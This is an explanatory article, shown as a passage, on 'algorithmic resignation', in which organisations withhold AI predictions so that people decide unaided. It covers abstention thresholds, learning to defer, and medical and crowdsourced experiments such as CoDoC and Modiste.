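# Algorithmic resignation: withholding AI assistance so that people decide unaided

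## What algorithmic resignation means

Algorithmic resignation is when an organisation deliberately withholds AI assistance in chosen cases so that a person decides without it. The idea belongs to the study of AI-assisted decision-making, where a model supplies a prediction and a doctor, loan officer or judge makes the decision. The organisation withholds assistance when it expects people to decide better or more appropriately without seeing a prediction.

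For example, a clinician might be treating a patient in acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. A model scores each disease from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more means that the disease is probably present. The clinician's screen shows scores for pneumonia and heart failure, but shows "the model defers to you" in place of the COPD score. She has to decide whether to give steroids, the standard treatment for COPD, using the chest X-ray, the laboratory results and the patient's history.

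In an online survey, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) showed hospital clinicians screens like this one, with a message that gave no diagnosis (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). Before continuing, each clinician in the group had to tick a statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that the clinician should make their own assessment.

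### The 2024 proposal

The name comes from Umang Bhatt, a machine-learning researcher then at New York University, and Holli Sargeant, a legal scholar at Cambridge. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024), published in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, describes organisations that "resign algorithmic assistance in favor of (unaided) human decision-making". In this definition the organisation resigns, giving up help it could have had, although the article's title and the message on the clinician's screen both suggest that the machine steps down. Whoever builds, buys or configures the system for the hospital chooses the cases in which to withhold help, and the software carries out that choice. The clinician has no say in this when she makes her decision, since there is no score for her to consult.

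Bhatt and Sargeant start with a lawsuit in which a California jury found in 2023 that Tesla's Autopilot was not to blame for a fatal crash, because Tesla had told its drivers to keep full control of the car. Such an instruction leaves the whole burden on the user, and even partial automation may make some users complacent. Bhatt and Sargeant would rather build restraint into the system beforehand than deal with the problem afterwards, as the law does with drunk drivers.

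They name three groups of grounds for resignation. One is the performance of the system. A case may be unlike anything in the model's training data (machine-learning researchers call this "out-of-distribution"), or the model may be highly uncertain about a familiar kind of case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys an older literature, going back to 1970, on models that can withhold predictions, and makes the same distinction between novelty and ambiguity. A hospital may be able to address novelty by collecting records of the kinds of patients missing from its model's training data. More records may not help with ambiguity if patients with and without a disease look alike on every measurement the hospital takes.

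Organisations can also decide when to withhold assistance based on the user's expertise. Bhatt and Sargeant suggest that junior doctors may gain more from assistance than senior ones, although a prediction might also check a senior doctor's overconfidence. An organisation has to distinguish accuracy from perceived expertise, which is users' own view of how expert they are. Bhatt's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Resignation*, reverse the article's suggestion by giving a senior doctor full access to a diagnostic system and adding friction for a junior doctor, with the note "learning opportunity". Both approaches can be sensible. A hospital will help the junior doctor if it wants the best decision today, but may hold back some of the help if it wants a competent senior doctor in ten years.

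The remaining grounds for withholding AI are the organisation's own rules and the law. A law firm might let its staff use ChatGPT for internal research but not in dealings with clients, or let paralegals use it for routine tasks but keep it out of the attorneys' legal advice. The model may be equally accurate in the permitted and prohibited uses, but they differ in who owes the client a competent professional judgment. European data protection law is a stricter constraint. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Having a person sign off on such a decision does not always exempt it. Bhatt and Sargeant cite an opinion from the EU's Court of Justice that a decision still counts as solely automated if the person cannot influence the link between the processing and the outcome. They argue that the organisation would have to bar access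 to the AI for decisions of this kind.

Barring access is the strongest measure. A language model might decline a question that borders on legal advice and offer general legal information instead. A weaker measure is to leave the output available but add friction, such as a reminder of the organisation's policy or a warning about the model's uncertainty. The mildest measures are disclaimers and guidance. Bhatt and Sargeant also include nudges towards using AI, such as a prompt that makes doctors look at the model's suggestion before they proceed, and they write of forcing assistance on members of the organisation who overestimate their own expertise. These measures fall outside the definition of algorithmic resignation, since a hospital that obliges a doctor to read a prediction is not withholding assistance. With them included, the proposal is closer to a general scheme for deciding who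 gets how much AI, and when.

Bhatt and Sargeant claim that the practice has financial, reputational and legal benefits. An organisation would save money by using AI where it adds most value and avoiding costly errors from relying on it elsewhere. It would show customers and the public that it uses AI in good faith, as a supplement to human judgment. It would also be readier for regulation such as the EU's AI Act, and less exposed to lawsuits over errors or breaches of privacy. Their most concrete legal example is an American attorney whom a court sanctioned for a brief, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited nonexistent judicial opinions. They write that resignation "could have prevented" such misuse. That may be true, but only where the employer controls the tool, and anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser.

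Bhatt and Sargeant also warn that managers or employees may want something other than what the owners want, and may use AI carelessly or too much because they gain personally while the firm bears the loss. Organisations can conflict in the same way. A hospital may favour AI for its efficiency and better diagnoses while an insurer worries about the cost. Bhatt and Sargeant propose oversight and rewards that realign these interests, but they don't go into further detail. The problem is worse than they suggest, because managers are also the people most likely to decide when the system withholds its predictions, and a manager whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed has a reason to keep it running.

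The article is a short proposal, and Bhatt and Sargeant report no experiment and measure none of the three benefits. They cite earlier research in which people who relied too heavily on AI did worse than they, or the AI, would have done alone. That research supports their view that overreliance is a problem, but it does not show that withholding AI assistance solves it. Their central empirical premise, that uncertain predictions "would likely degrade" people's decisions, is a conjecture that others have had to test.

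### What resignation is not

A doctor who glances at a score and disregards it has declined assistance that she was given. Human factors research calls this disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the term "disuse" to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described disuse (relying too little) and misuse (relying too much) as opposite failures. A related term, algorithm aversion, covers people who ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether. Resignation differs from both disuse and aversion because it takes the choice away from the individual, which protects her from bad advice but also deprives her of good advice she might have used.

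Algorithmic resignation also differs from a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a weapon. The reason for withholding help distinguishes the two better than the wording of the response. The chatbot's developer fears what someone might do with a correct answer, whereas an organisation that withholds assistance usually fears that its own staff will rely on a wrong one. The two do overlap. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, groups refusals on grounds of harm with answers like "I don't know", and the model that declines to give legal advice in Bhatt and Sargeant's example behaves much like a chatbot with a safety rule.

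Resignation also leaves the system in service. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) uses "abandonment" for an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its harms, whereas the hospital that withholds one COPD score still uses its system. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) blurs this distinction by describing Bhatt and Sargeant's idea as the intentional decommissioning of deployed algorithms under certain conditions, which sounds more final than the original. Usage has also narrowed. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), which Bhatt and Sargeant wrote with four others, lists "algorithmic resignation" as another name for withholding uncertain predictions. In the 2024 sense, resignation is a broader policy, and withholding is the most common way to carry it out.

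### The terms

*Unequal Uncertainty* uses x for what is known about a case, f(x) for the model's prediction, and r for the person who decides. The person makes an unaided decision, r(x), without seeing the prediction for that case, and an aided decision, r(x; f(x)), after seeing it. This notation treats r(x) as the same whether the system has just withheld a prediction or was never used. But the clinician with the missing COPD score, who decides about COPD unaided, can see two other scores and knows that the system withheld this one. Jabbour and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether that makes a difference.

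The main reason to prefer an unaided decision is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes users who "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information", and reports evidence of the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, among other settings. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the result. In older work on aviation and on monitoring tasks, people acted on a system's wrong advice and also overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag. Withholding a prediction prevents the first error, but it might make the second worse if a busy clinician takes the missing prediction to mean that nothing is wrong. This is presumably why Jabbour and colleagues made their clinicians tick the statement about what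 the message meant.

To withhold the right predictions, an organisation needs some measure of doubt. Sargeant and colleagues use Shannon entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the model gives a probability of 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. The organisation picks an uncertainty threshold, and the system abstains or warns when entropy is above it. If the threshold is 0.9, every prediction with a probability between about 32% and 68% exceeds it. A prediction of 80% has an entropy of about 0.72, so the system shows it to the user without a warning.

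All this requires the model to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases to which it gives 80%, about 80% should turn out as predicted. But a well-calibrated model is not necessarily accurate. In the hospital data that Jabbour and colleagues used to set their model's cut-offs, 31% of patients had pneumonia. A model that gave every one of those patients a 31% chance of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to treat. Some models also display scores that are not probabilities. Jabbour and colleagues rescaled their model's scores to put the cut-off for each disease at 50, so a COPD score of 50 did not mean a 50% chance of COPD.

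Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives its prediction. In the clinicians' survey, the model made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, and the researchers marked 28 for withholding, so coverage was about 79%. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a model can raise its accuracy on the predictions it gives by withholding all but the most confident ones, which lowers coverage. They add that a model that hardly ever predicts is as impractical as one that nearly always predicts and is often wrong. Every threshold therefore sets a balance between accuracy and coverage, and someone has to handle the withheld cases.

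Three techniques build on these quantities. Selective abstention withholds an individual prediction when its uncertainty exceeds the threshold. Selective friction shows the uncertain prediction with a warning or a step that slows the user down. In learning to defer, developers train the system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human's, so the choice can depend on both the human's skill and the model's uncertainty.

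### Five choices for a doubtful case

Suppose the model puts the chance of COPD at 55%, well inside the doubtful band. The hospital can withhold the prediction and have the clinician decide unaided, as on the screen described above. It can choose who sees the figure by expertise, showing it to a first-year doctor but not to a lung specialist, or the reverse. It can show the 55% to everyone with a warning attached. It can let the algorithm decide, which is the opposite of resignation but has some support from bail decisions, where *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* finds that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Or an organisation can reserve a class of decisions to people from the start, as the law firm does when it keeps ChatGPT out of its attorneys' advice. Such a rule applies even when the model's confidence is 99%.

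## The case for withholding uncertain predictions

A hospital that hides the 55% COPD estimate expects its clinician to decide better without it. Automation bias can make people less accurate than they would be with no advice, although a clinician who knew exactly how far to trust the estimate would lose nothing by seeing it. A model's uncertain predictions are wrong more often than its confident ones, so the argument is that the hospital should hide the uncertain ones and show the rest.

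Training may not correct the bias. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence scores of medical AI models, cites a study in which biased or overconfident output made clinicians less accurate even after training in AI literacy.

The hospital could instead print the model's confidence beside each prediction and let the clinician decide how much weight to give it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) cites several experiments in which people struggled to judge from a stated confidence when to trust a prediction. Calibration doesn't solve this, because a calibrated 70% is correct on average over all the patients who get that score, while the clinician is looking at one patient and has her own suspicion about the diagnosis. Among patients whom she already strongly suspects of having COPD, a higher score from the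 model may not mean a higher chance of disease. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a rational expert who trusts predictions more when their calibrated confidence is higher may never reach the best decisions.

Experience might teach her when to trust the model, but she would have to learn this for each combination of her confidence and the model's. If she has five levels of confidence and the model has 100, there are 500 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that in the worst case her total loss over T decisions, compared with the best possible policy, grows at least in proportion to √(|H|·|B|·T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of confidence levels that the person and the model have. This holds even if she finds out the right answer after every decision, which many clinicians can't count on.

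### When hiding advice helps

With r(x) and r(x; f(x)) again standing for the unaided and aided decisions, and y for the correct answer, the system should withhold its prediction on case x when

P(r(x) ≠ y) < P(r(x; f(x)) ≠ y),

that is, when the person's expected error is lower unaided than aided. The model's uncertainty appears nowhere in this condition. An organisation uses uncertainty as a stand-in, because it can compute the uncertainty of every new prediction but can only estimate the two error rates from past cases. Sargeant and colleagues point out that selective abstention assumes the condition holds whenever the model is uncertain, and they call this assumption "frequently unwarranted".

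The stand-in works only if wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good. Suppose that the model is right on a share a of some group of cases, that right advice raises the person's accuracy by G percentage points, and that wrong advice lowers it by L points. Showing the predictions then changes her accuracy by aG − (1 − a)L on average, which is negative when

a < L / (G + L).

If right advice adds 7 points and wrong advice takes away 28, the hospital should withhold predictions wherever the model is right less than 80% of the time. If the two effects are the same size, the break-even point falls to 50%. The hospital would then have no reason to withhold a well-calibrated model's predictions on yes-or-no questions, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

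There is some reason to expect wrong advice to harm competent people's decisions more than right advice helps them, because right advice can't improve a decision that was already right. Suppose a clinician working alone is right on 80% of the cases the model gets right and 65% of the cases it gets wrong. The model's advice can raise her accuracy by at most 20 points on the first group, but could lower it by up to 65 points on the second.

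In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a model is confident about 800 and uncertain about 200. People who see its predictions are 93% accurate on the confident cases and 68% accurate on the uncertain ones. Without the predictions, they are 75% accurate on the uncertain cases, so withholding those 200 predictions would raise overall accuracy from 88% to 89.4%.

| Policy | Correct on 800 confident cases | Correct on 200 uncertain cases | Overall accuracy |
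|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the prediction | 744 | 136 | 88.0% |
| Withhold uncertain predictions | 744 | 150 | 89.4% |

Withholding produces 14 more correct decisions, but it also hides useful advice. If the model is right on 60% of the uncertain cases, the system hides 120 right predictions along with 80 wrong ones. With the gains and losses assumed above, showing the right predictions would have added 8.4 correct decisions and showing the wrong ones would have removed 22.4, a net loss of 14. A calibrated model that gives its answer a 60% chance is still right more often than not, so Bhatt and Sargeant overstate what calibration guarantees when they describe well-calibrated systems as "confident when correct and uncertain when incorrect".

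A gain of this size is easy to lose. It disappears if clinicians are only 68% accurate when they know that the system has withheld a prediction, which could happen if the message changes how they work. It also disappears if the hospital withholds too many predictions. Suppose the hospital extends the policy to another 200 cases, on which clinicians are 88% accurate with the prediction and 81% accurate without it. They would make 14 fewer correct decisions, which would return overall accuracy to 88.0%, and coverage would fall from 80% to 60%.

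The example also depends on the person having something to contribute when the model is uncertain. A clinician can examine the patient and ask about her smoking. Sargeant and colleagues discuss loans and criminal sentences, where the model predicts whether someone will default or reoffend, and note that a person deciding unaided has no better access to the future than the model does. A loan officer may still know something about an applicant that isn't in the lender's data. If he doesn't, the case for withholding the prediction is much weaker.

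### Setting the threshold

The oldest rule for abstaining comes from pattern recognition, the field that taught machines to read printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best way to trade errors against rejections, meaning cases on which the machine gives no answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost c, and let p be the probability of the model's most likely answer. Giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, and abstaining costs c. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when

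p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.25, the system abstains below 75% confidence. It withholds the COPD estimate of 55%, which has an expected loss of 0.45, but would show an estimate of 80%, which has an expected loss of 0.20. Setting c at 0.25 means treating four abstentions as being as bad as one error, a judgment the hospital has to make. If it sets c above 0.5, the system will never abstain on a yes-or-no question.

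For any error rate, Chow's rule withholds as few predictions as possible, provided the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule loses this guarantee when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

A hospital that can't put a price on abstention can set a limit on errors instead. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the example of a user who asks for an error rate of no more than 2% and wants the greatest coverage compatible with it. The limit applies only to the cases on which the system gives its prediction:

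error on covered cases = (share of all cases that the system covers and gets wrong) / coverage.

Suppose the model in the invented example is right on 96% of its confident cases and 60% of its uncertain ones. With full coverage it makes 32 + 80 = 112 errors in 1,000 cases, a rate of 11.2%. At 80% coverage it makes 32 errors in 800, or 4%. The hospital can plot the error rate at every level of coverage to see whether it can reach 2% and how many predictions it would have to give up.

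The 4% error rate that a supplier might advertise to the hospital leaves out the 200 withheld cases. A person who decides those cases with 75% accuracy will make 50 errors.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also ask when a system can avoid all errors. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits the training examples and predicts only where all of those rules agree. If one of them is the true rule, a unanimous answer can't be wrong. When the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of withheld cases shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, the system can be forced to withhold every prediction. This happens for some distributions of cases even with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

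These proofs assume that some rule classifies every case correctly, which is unrealistic in medicine, where two patients with identical measurements may have different diseases. Later methods require only a low error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user set the acceptable error rate for a trained neural network, which then rejects as many cases as needed to meet that rate with high probability. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats this as a separate problem from Chow's, because it maximises coverage under a cap on errors and needs no penalty for abstention.

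For yes-or-no questions, the entropy threshold that Sargeant and colleagues use is equivalent to Chow's rule. A threshold of 0.9 bits means abstaining whenever the likelier answer has a probability below 68%, which is the same as setting c to about 0.32. A c of 0.25 corresponds to a threshold of 0.81 bits, and the 80% break-even point calculated above corresponds to 0.72 bits.

With three or more possible answers, the two rules can disagree. The general formula for entropy is

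H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Suppose that exactly one of three diseases explains a patient's breathlessness. Probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% have an entropy of 1.37 bits, while probabilities of 55%, 45% and 0% have an entropy of 0.99 bits. A hospital that abstains below 58% would withhold only the second prediction, and a hospital with an entropy threshold of 1.2 bits would withhold only the first. Chow's rule is the better choice if all errors cost the same, because the first prediction is more likely to be right. Entropy also counts how widely the doubt is spread, which may matter to a clinician choosing the next test.

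### Deferring a decision and hiding advice

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, however skilled the person who takes over the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. When the doctor knows another illness well, the model should defer on those cases more readily than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

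Madras and colleagues call their method learning to defer. When the model defers, they train it with the loss from the person's decision on that case instead of a fixed penalty for abstaining, so it learns when to defer from both its own mistakes and the person's. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's loss is the same on every case. They tested the method with three simulated decision-makers (one accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent) because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Deferring made the combined systems more accurate, fairer or both.

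Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the ideal rule. If m is the expert's answer, the system should defer on case x when

maxᵧ P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x).

The model defers when the probability of its most likely answer is lower than the probability that the expert gets the case right. This is Chow's rule with c, the penalty for abstaining, replaced by the expert's chance of error on that case. A network can learn this rule from data if it has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". Training rewards the right answer on every example and also rewards deferring on the examples the expert got right.

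Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together because a simple model can't predict every case well. In one of their illustrations, the cases fall into two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained to fit both groups fits neither. It works better to fit the model to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. They tested the method on everyday images, hate speech and chest X-rays, although the experts for the X-rays were synthetic.

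Learning to defer and abstention can require opposite actions, although Sargeant and colleagues list the first as another name for the second. In learning to defer, the model's answer is final on the cases it decides, so the system only has to compare the model alone with the person alone. A system that hides advice leaves every decision to the person, so it has to compare her accuracy with and without the prediction.

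Suppose the model is 77% accurate on a certain type of case and the clinician is 75% accurate alone. Under the gains and losses assumed earlier, showing her the predictions lowers her accuracy to about 74%. A system designed to defer to her when she is more accurate would decide these cases itself, but a system designed to advise her should withhold its predictions because she does better without them.

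Deferral can also look better than withholding even when the two do equally well on uncertain cases. In the invented 1,000 cases, the model decides the 800 confident ones and gets 768 right, and the clinicians get 150 of the other 200 right. Overall accuracy is 91.8%, compared with 89.4% under withholding. The whole difference comes from the confident cases, where the model alone was 96% accurate and clinicians who saw its predictions were only 93% accurate. A hospital that must have a person make every diagnosis can't get that gain, and the European limits on solely automated decisions may rule it out elsewhere.

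### Tests on medical images

Researchers at Google and DeepMind built an early medical demonstration called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). They described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al.), and published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model without changing it. It uses the model's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease in each past case to estimate whether the model or the clinician is more reliable at each score. Typically, it accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinician in between.

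The largest breast cancer test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each British mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred some cases to this full process, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The number of women called back for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and the system detected cancer at the same rate as the readers.

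Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, meaning callbacks of women without cancer. The preprint's results table suggests a slightly smaller reduction of about a fifth, with specificity, the share of healthy women whom the system correctly clears, rising from 96.1% to 96.9%. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it also deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the model did worse than the human reader.

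In an American dataset, with a model from a different developer, CoDoC had a specificity of 90.9%, compared with the radiologists' 84.5%, and found the same share of cancers (96.7%). But that test set contained only about 30 exams with malignant lesions, so one more missed cancer would have lowered the detection rate by over three percentage points.

The tuberculosis results are more useful for deciding when to withhold. Dvijotham and colleagues took chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka and paired CoDoC with five commercial AI systems. Deferring some cases to radiologists reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the systems, but didn't help the two strongest. The researchers then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and allowing it up to ten ranges of scores in which to defer, and it still gained almost nothing with those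 two. Both systems presumably had doubtful cases too, and an uncertainty threshold would have sent those cases to radiologists, even though the radiologists weren't enough better than the AI in any range of scores for deferring to help.

All these results were simulated from past decisions. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), written by two members of the team, calls the research "purely theoretical" and says that none of it took place in a real clinic. When CoDoC "deferred" a mammogram, the researchers looked up what the readers had concluded years before. Those readers had seen a normal mixture of easy and hard cases, and no system had told them that it was leaving a case to them. The researchers also never compared a clinician's decisions with and without the model's prediction. CoDoC's gains support dividing cases between people and machines, but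 are at most indirect evidence for hiding advice.

Later work allows a system to defer to more than one expert, as *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026) proposes for glaucoma screening. However, according to *OmniMed-Jev*, a 2025 study by Fanconi and van der Schaar found that cascading medical questions, or passing them on when confidence is low, did not improve cost-efficiency.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) address hiding advice more directly in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. Their system can let the AI decide, or send the case to a radiologist with or without the AI's prediction. They used a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues treated their pooled opinions as those of a single expert.

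Seeing the AI's prediction barely changed the radiologists' pooled accuracy, which was 91.9% without it and 92.3% with it. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate. Choosing among these three options for each case raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. Ordinary learning to defer, which never shows the radiologist a prediction, reached only 92.0%. This suggests that the benefit of advice varies considerably from case to case even when the average is close to zero.

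It is still a simulation from past readings on a small set of images. Sun and colleagues repeated it on two larger datasets and again found gains, but they had to simulate the AI-assisted readings because those datasets contained none. They also don't report how the system would do if a radiologist had to make every decision, and a hospital considering algorithmic resignation would need that comparison.

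The system did just as well, at 97.5%, when its only input was the name of the disease. Without the X-ray or the AI's output, it couldn't have been responding to the model's uncertainty about a particular patient. It could only make one fixed choice for each disease, and a hospital could print those choices on a single sheet of paper.

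## The case for giving assistance according to the user's expertise

Under the rules that worked for Sun and colleagues, the choice is fixed for each disease and is the same for every radiologist. But a lung specialist and a first-year doctor may need different rules. The specialist has less to learn from a COPD score and is more likely to notice when it is wrong. Bhatt and Sargeant therefore want organisations to consider who is using a system as well as how uncertain its predictions are.

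### How expertise changes the value of advice

Novices have more to gain from good advice because they make more mistakes that advice could correct. *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 test of AI assistance with medical scans, reports the largest gains among radiologists with little experience. But the evidence is thin. Overall, the radiologists listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 181 of 240 readings without AI and 188 with it, a difference that could be chance. They also did the unassisted readings first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

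Novices are probably also the worst at spotting bad advice, since it is hard to recognize a wrong answer without some idea of the right one. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a review of earlier studies, finds that among clinicians using AI, juniors were less accurate than seniors after adjusting for the type of scan. But the juniors were presumably less accurate without AI too, so this comparison can't show which group AI helped more.

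The break-even point from the previous section, L / (G + L), combines the two effects, where G is what a person gains from right advice and L is what she loses from wrong advice. The table shows three invented clinicians. Each of them, working alone, is as accurate on the cases the model gets right as on the cases it gets wrong.

| Clinician | Accuracy alone | After right advice | After wrong advice | Advice helps if it is right more than |
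|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 85% | 92% | 70% | 68% of the time |
| First-year doctor | 60% | 90% | 20% | 57% of the time |
| Second-year doctor | 70% | 90% | 10% | 75% of the time |

The specialist gains 7 points from right advice and loses 15 from wrong advice, so she breaks even when the model is right 15/22, or 68%, of the time. The first-year doctor loses more from wrong advice than the specialist does, but she gains so much from right advice that she can use a less accurate model. The second-year doctor performs better unaided than the first-year doctor, but she follows wrong advice so readily that she needs a more accurate model than the specialist does.

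If the model is right on 70% of some group of cases, showing its predictions raises the first-year doctor's accuracy by 9 points and the specialist's by 0.4, but lowers the second-year doctor's by 4. Low expertise alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to withhold the predictions, because a hospital that withheld them from all its junior doctors would prevent the second-year doctor's loss but also the first-year doctor's larger gain.

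How readily people follow advice depends partly on how expert they believe they are, so an experiment on abstention in financial decisions, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), balanced its groups by this belief. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) cites research in which people who were more confident in their own decision were less likely to accept advice that contradicted it. The paper adds that this confidence is rarely a good guide to accuracy.

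An overconfident doctor may ignore right and wrong advice alike, in which case her G and L are both close to zero. Bhatt and Sargeant would force assistance on her, but she may still ignore the prediction on her screen. They would also revoke access for people who "undermine their abilities", which presumably means people who give up their own sound judgments when the system disagrees. The second-year doctor does this, so withholding assistance from her makes sense.

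### Modiste

An organisation rarely knows a person's G and L in advance. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a program that tries to learn what each person needs while she works and tailors its help to her.

Modiste treats the choice of help as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each one only by playing it. He has to divide his plays between machines he has rarely tried and the one that has paid best so far. In Modiste, the machines correspond to forms of support, such as no help, a model's prediction or a summary of other people's opinions. The problem is "contextual" because the best form of support can differ from case to case.

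For each case, Modiste picks a form of support, the person answers, and the program records whether she was right before it chooses support for the next case. Let r_A(x; h) be the probability that person h answers case x wrongly with support A. The best policy is

π*(x) = argmin_A r_A(x; h),

which means choosing the support with the lowest expected error. If the only options are deciding alone and seeing the model's prediction, this is the previous section's condition for withholding. Modiste estimates both error rates from the person's own answers.

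Bhatt and colleagues built two versions. One uses LinUCB, an existing algorithm that describes each case by a list of numbers, x, and estimates the person's error as a weighted sum of them. Each form of support has its own weights, θ_A. The program chooses the support with the lowest value of

θ_A · x − α √(xᵀ M_A⁻¹ x).

The matrix M_A summarises the cases the person has already answered with support A. The square root is large when few of those cases resemble x, so subtracting it makes the program more likely to choose support that has little data from similar cases. The constant α sets the weight of the square root.

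The other version looks at the person's nearest neighbours, the cases she has already answered that are most similar to the current one. In the tests with people it used eight. Suppose she answered five of the eight alone and got one wrong, and answered three with the model's prediction and got two wrong. Her error rates are 20% and 67%, so Modiste would withhold the prediction, although it would be relying on very few answers. This version chooses support at random for the first 25 cases. After that it mostly chooses whatever has worked best, and occasionally chooses at random.

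Bhatt and colleagues first tested Modiste on simulated people, whose strengths and weaknesses they based on data from 20 real participants. Modiste helped most when the best form of support varied by subject. When such simulated people answered exam questions, the nearest-neighbour version came within 5 percentage points of the lowest achievable error rate, while always showing a language model's answer came within 12. Personalising support did not help when the simulated people did equally well with every form.

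The researchers then recruited 80 people online. Thirty of them classified 100 small photographs of birds, deer, cats, horses and frogs. Every photograph except those of birds was blurred, so people needed help with the other four animals. One form of support was a simulated model that classified deer and cats correctly and got everything else wrong. Another showed the labels that about 50 earlier viewers had given the photograph, which were informative only for horses and frogs.

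On the last ten photographs, people using either version of Modiste made fewer errors than people who always had the same form of support. The nearest-neighbour version did significantly better than every alternative, although each group had only five people and so gave 50 answers. The test gives little evidence about differences between people, because the best policy was much the same for all of them. They could all recognise a clear photograph of a bird, and none could rely on their eyes for a blurred deer. The nearest-neighbour version also beat a single policy for everyone, which the researchers made by majority vote from ten policies learned earlier, but that may be because those ten policies were imperfect.

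The other 50 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, either alone or with help from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022. The model answered 87% to 91% of the questions correctly in three of the subjects but only 29% in mathematics, where the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy.

People using Modiste did better than people working alone, but on average no better than people who always saw the language model's answers. Most participants were better off with the model, so withholding its answers could help them only a little. With Modiste, results varied less from person to person, and it often learned to withhold mathematics answers, particularly from people who were good at mathematics. A current language model would get nearly all of those mathematics questions right, which would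 remove the main reason to withhold anything in this test.

The participants' comments fit the idea that novices have trouble checking advice. One participant disagreed with the AI on mathematics, where its work was easy to check, but relied on it for computer science because they knew "nothing about any question" on the subject. A single rating of this person's expertise would have missed that they were an expert in one subject and a novice in the other within half an hour. Another participant admitted to sometimes trusting the AI too much "instead of thinking the answer through".

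Modiste also needs the right answer soon after each decision. The participants found out at once whether they and the AI had been right, but clinicians often have to wait.

### Learning when to advise

A system can also respond to expertise without any record of the individual. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) have the person answer first, and show the algorithm's answer only when it is likely to be more accurate than the person's. They studied pretrial release decisions for American defendants, in which the person estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. In data from an earlier experiment, people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's 66% of the time.

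Noti and Chen trained their system on 6,250 estimates by 250 people, labelling each estimate by whether the algorithm had done better. They then asked 1,096 people online to estimate the risk for 50 defendants each. The table compares four of their groups. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. An estimate above 30% counts as high risk.

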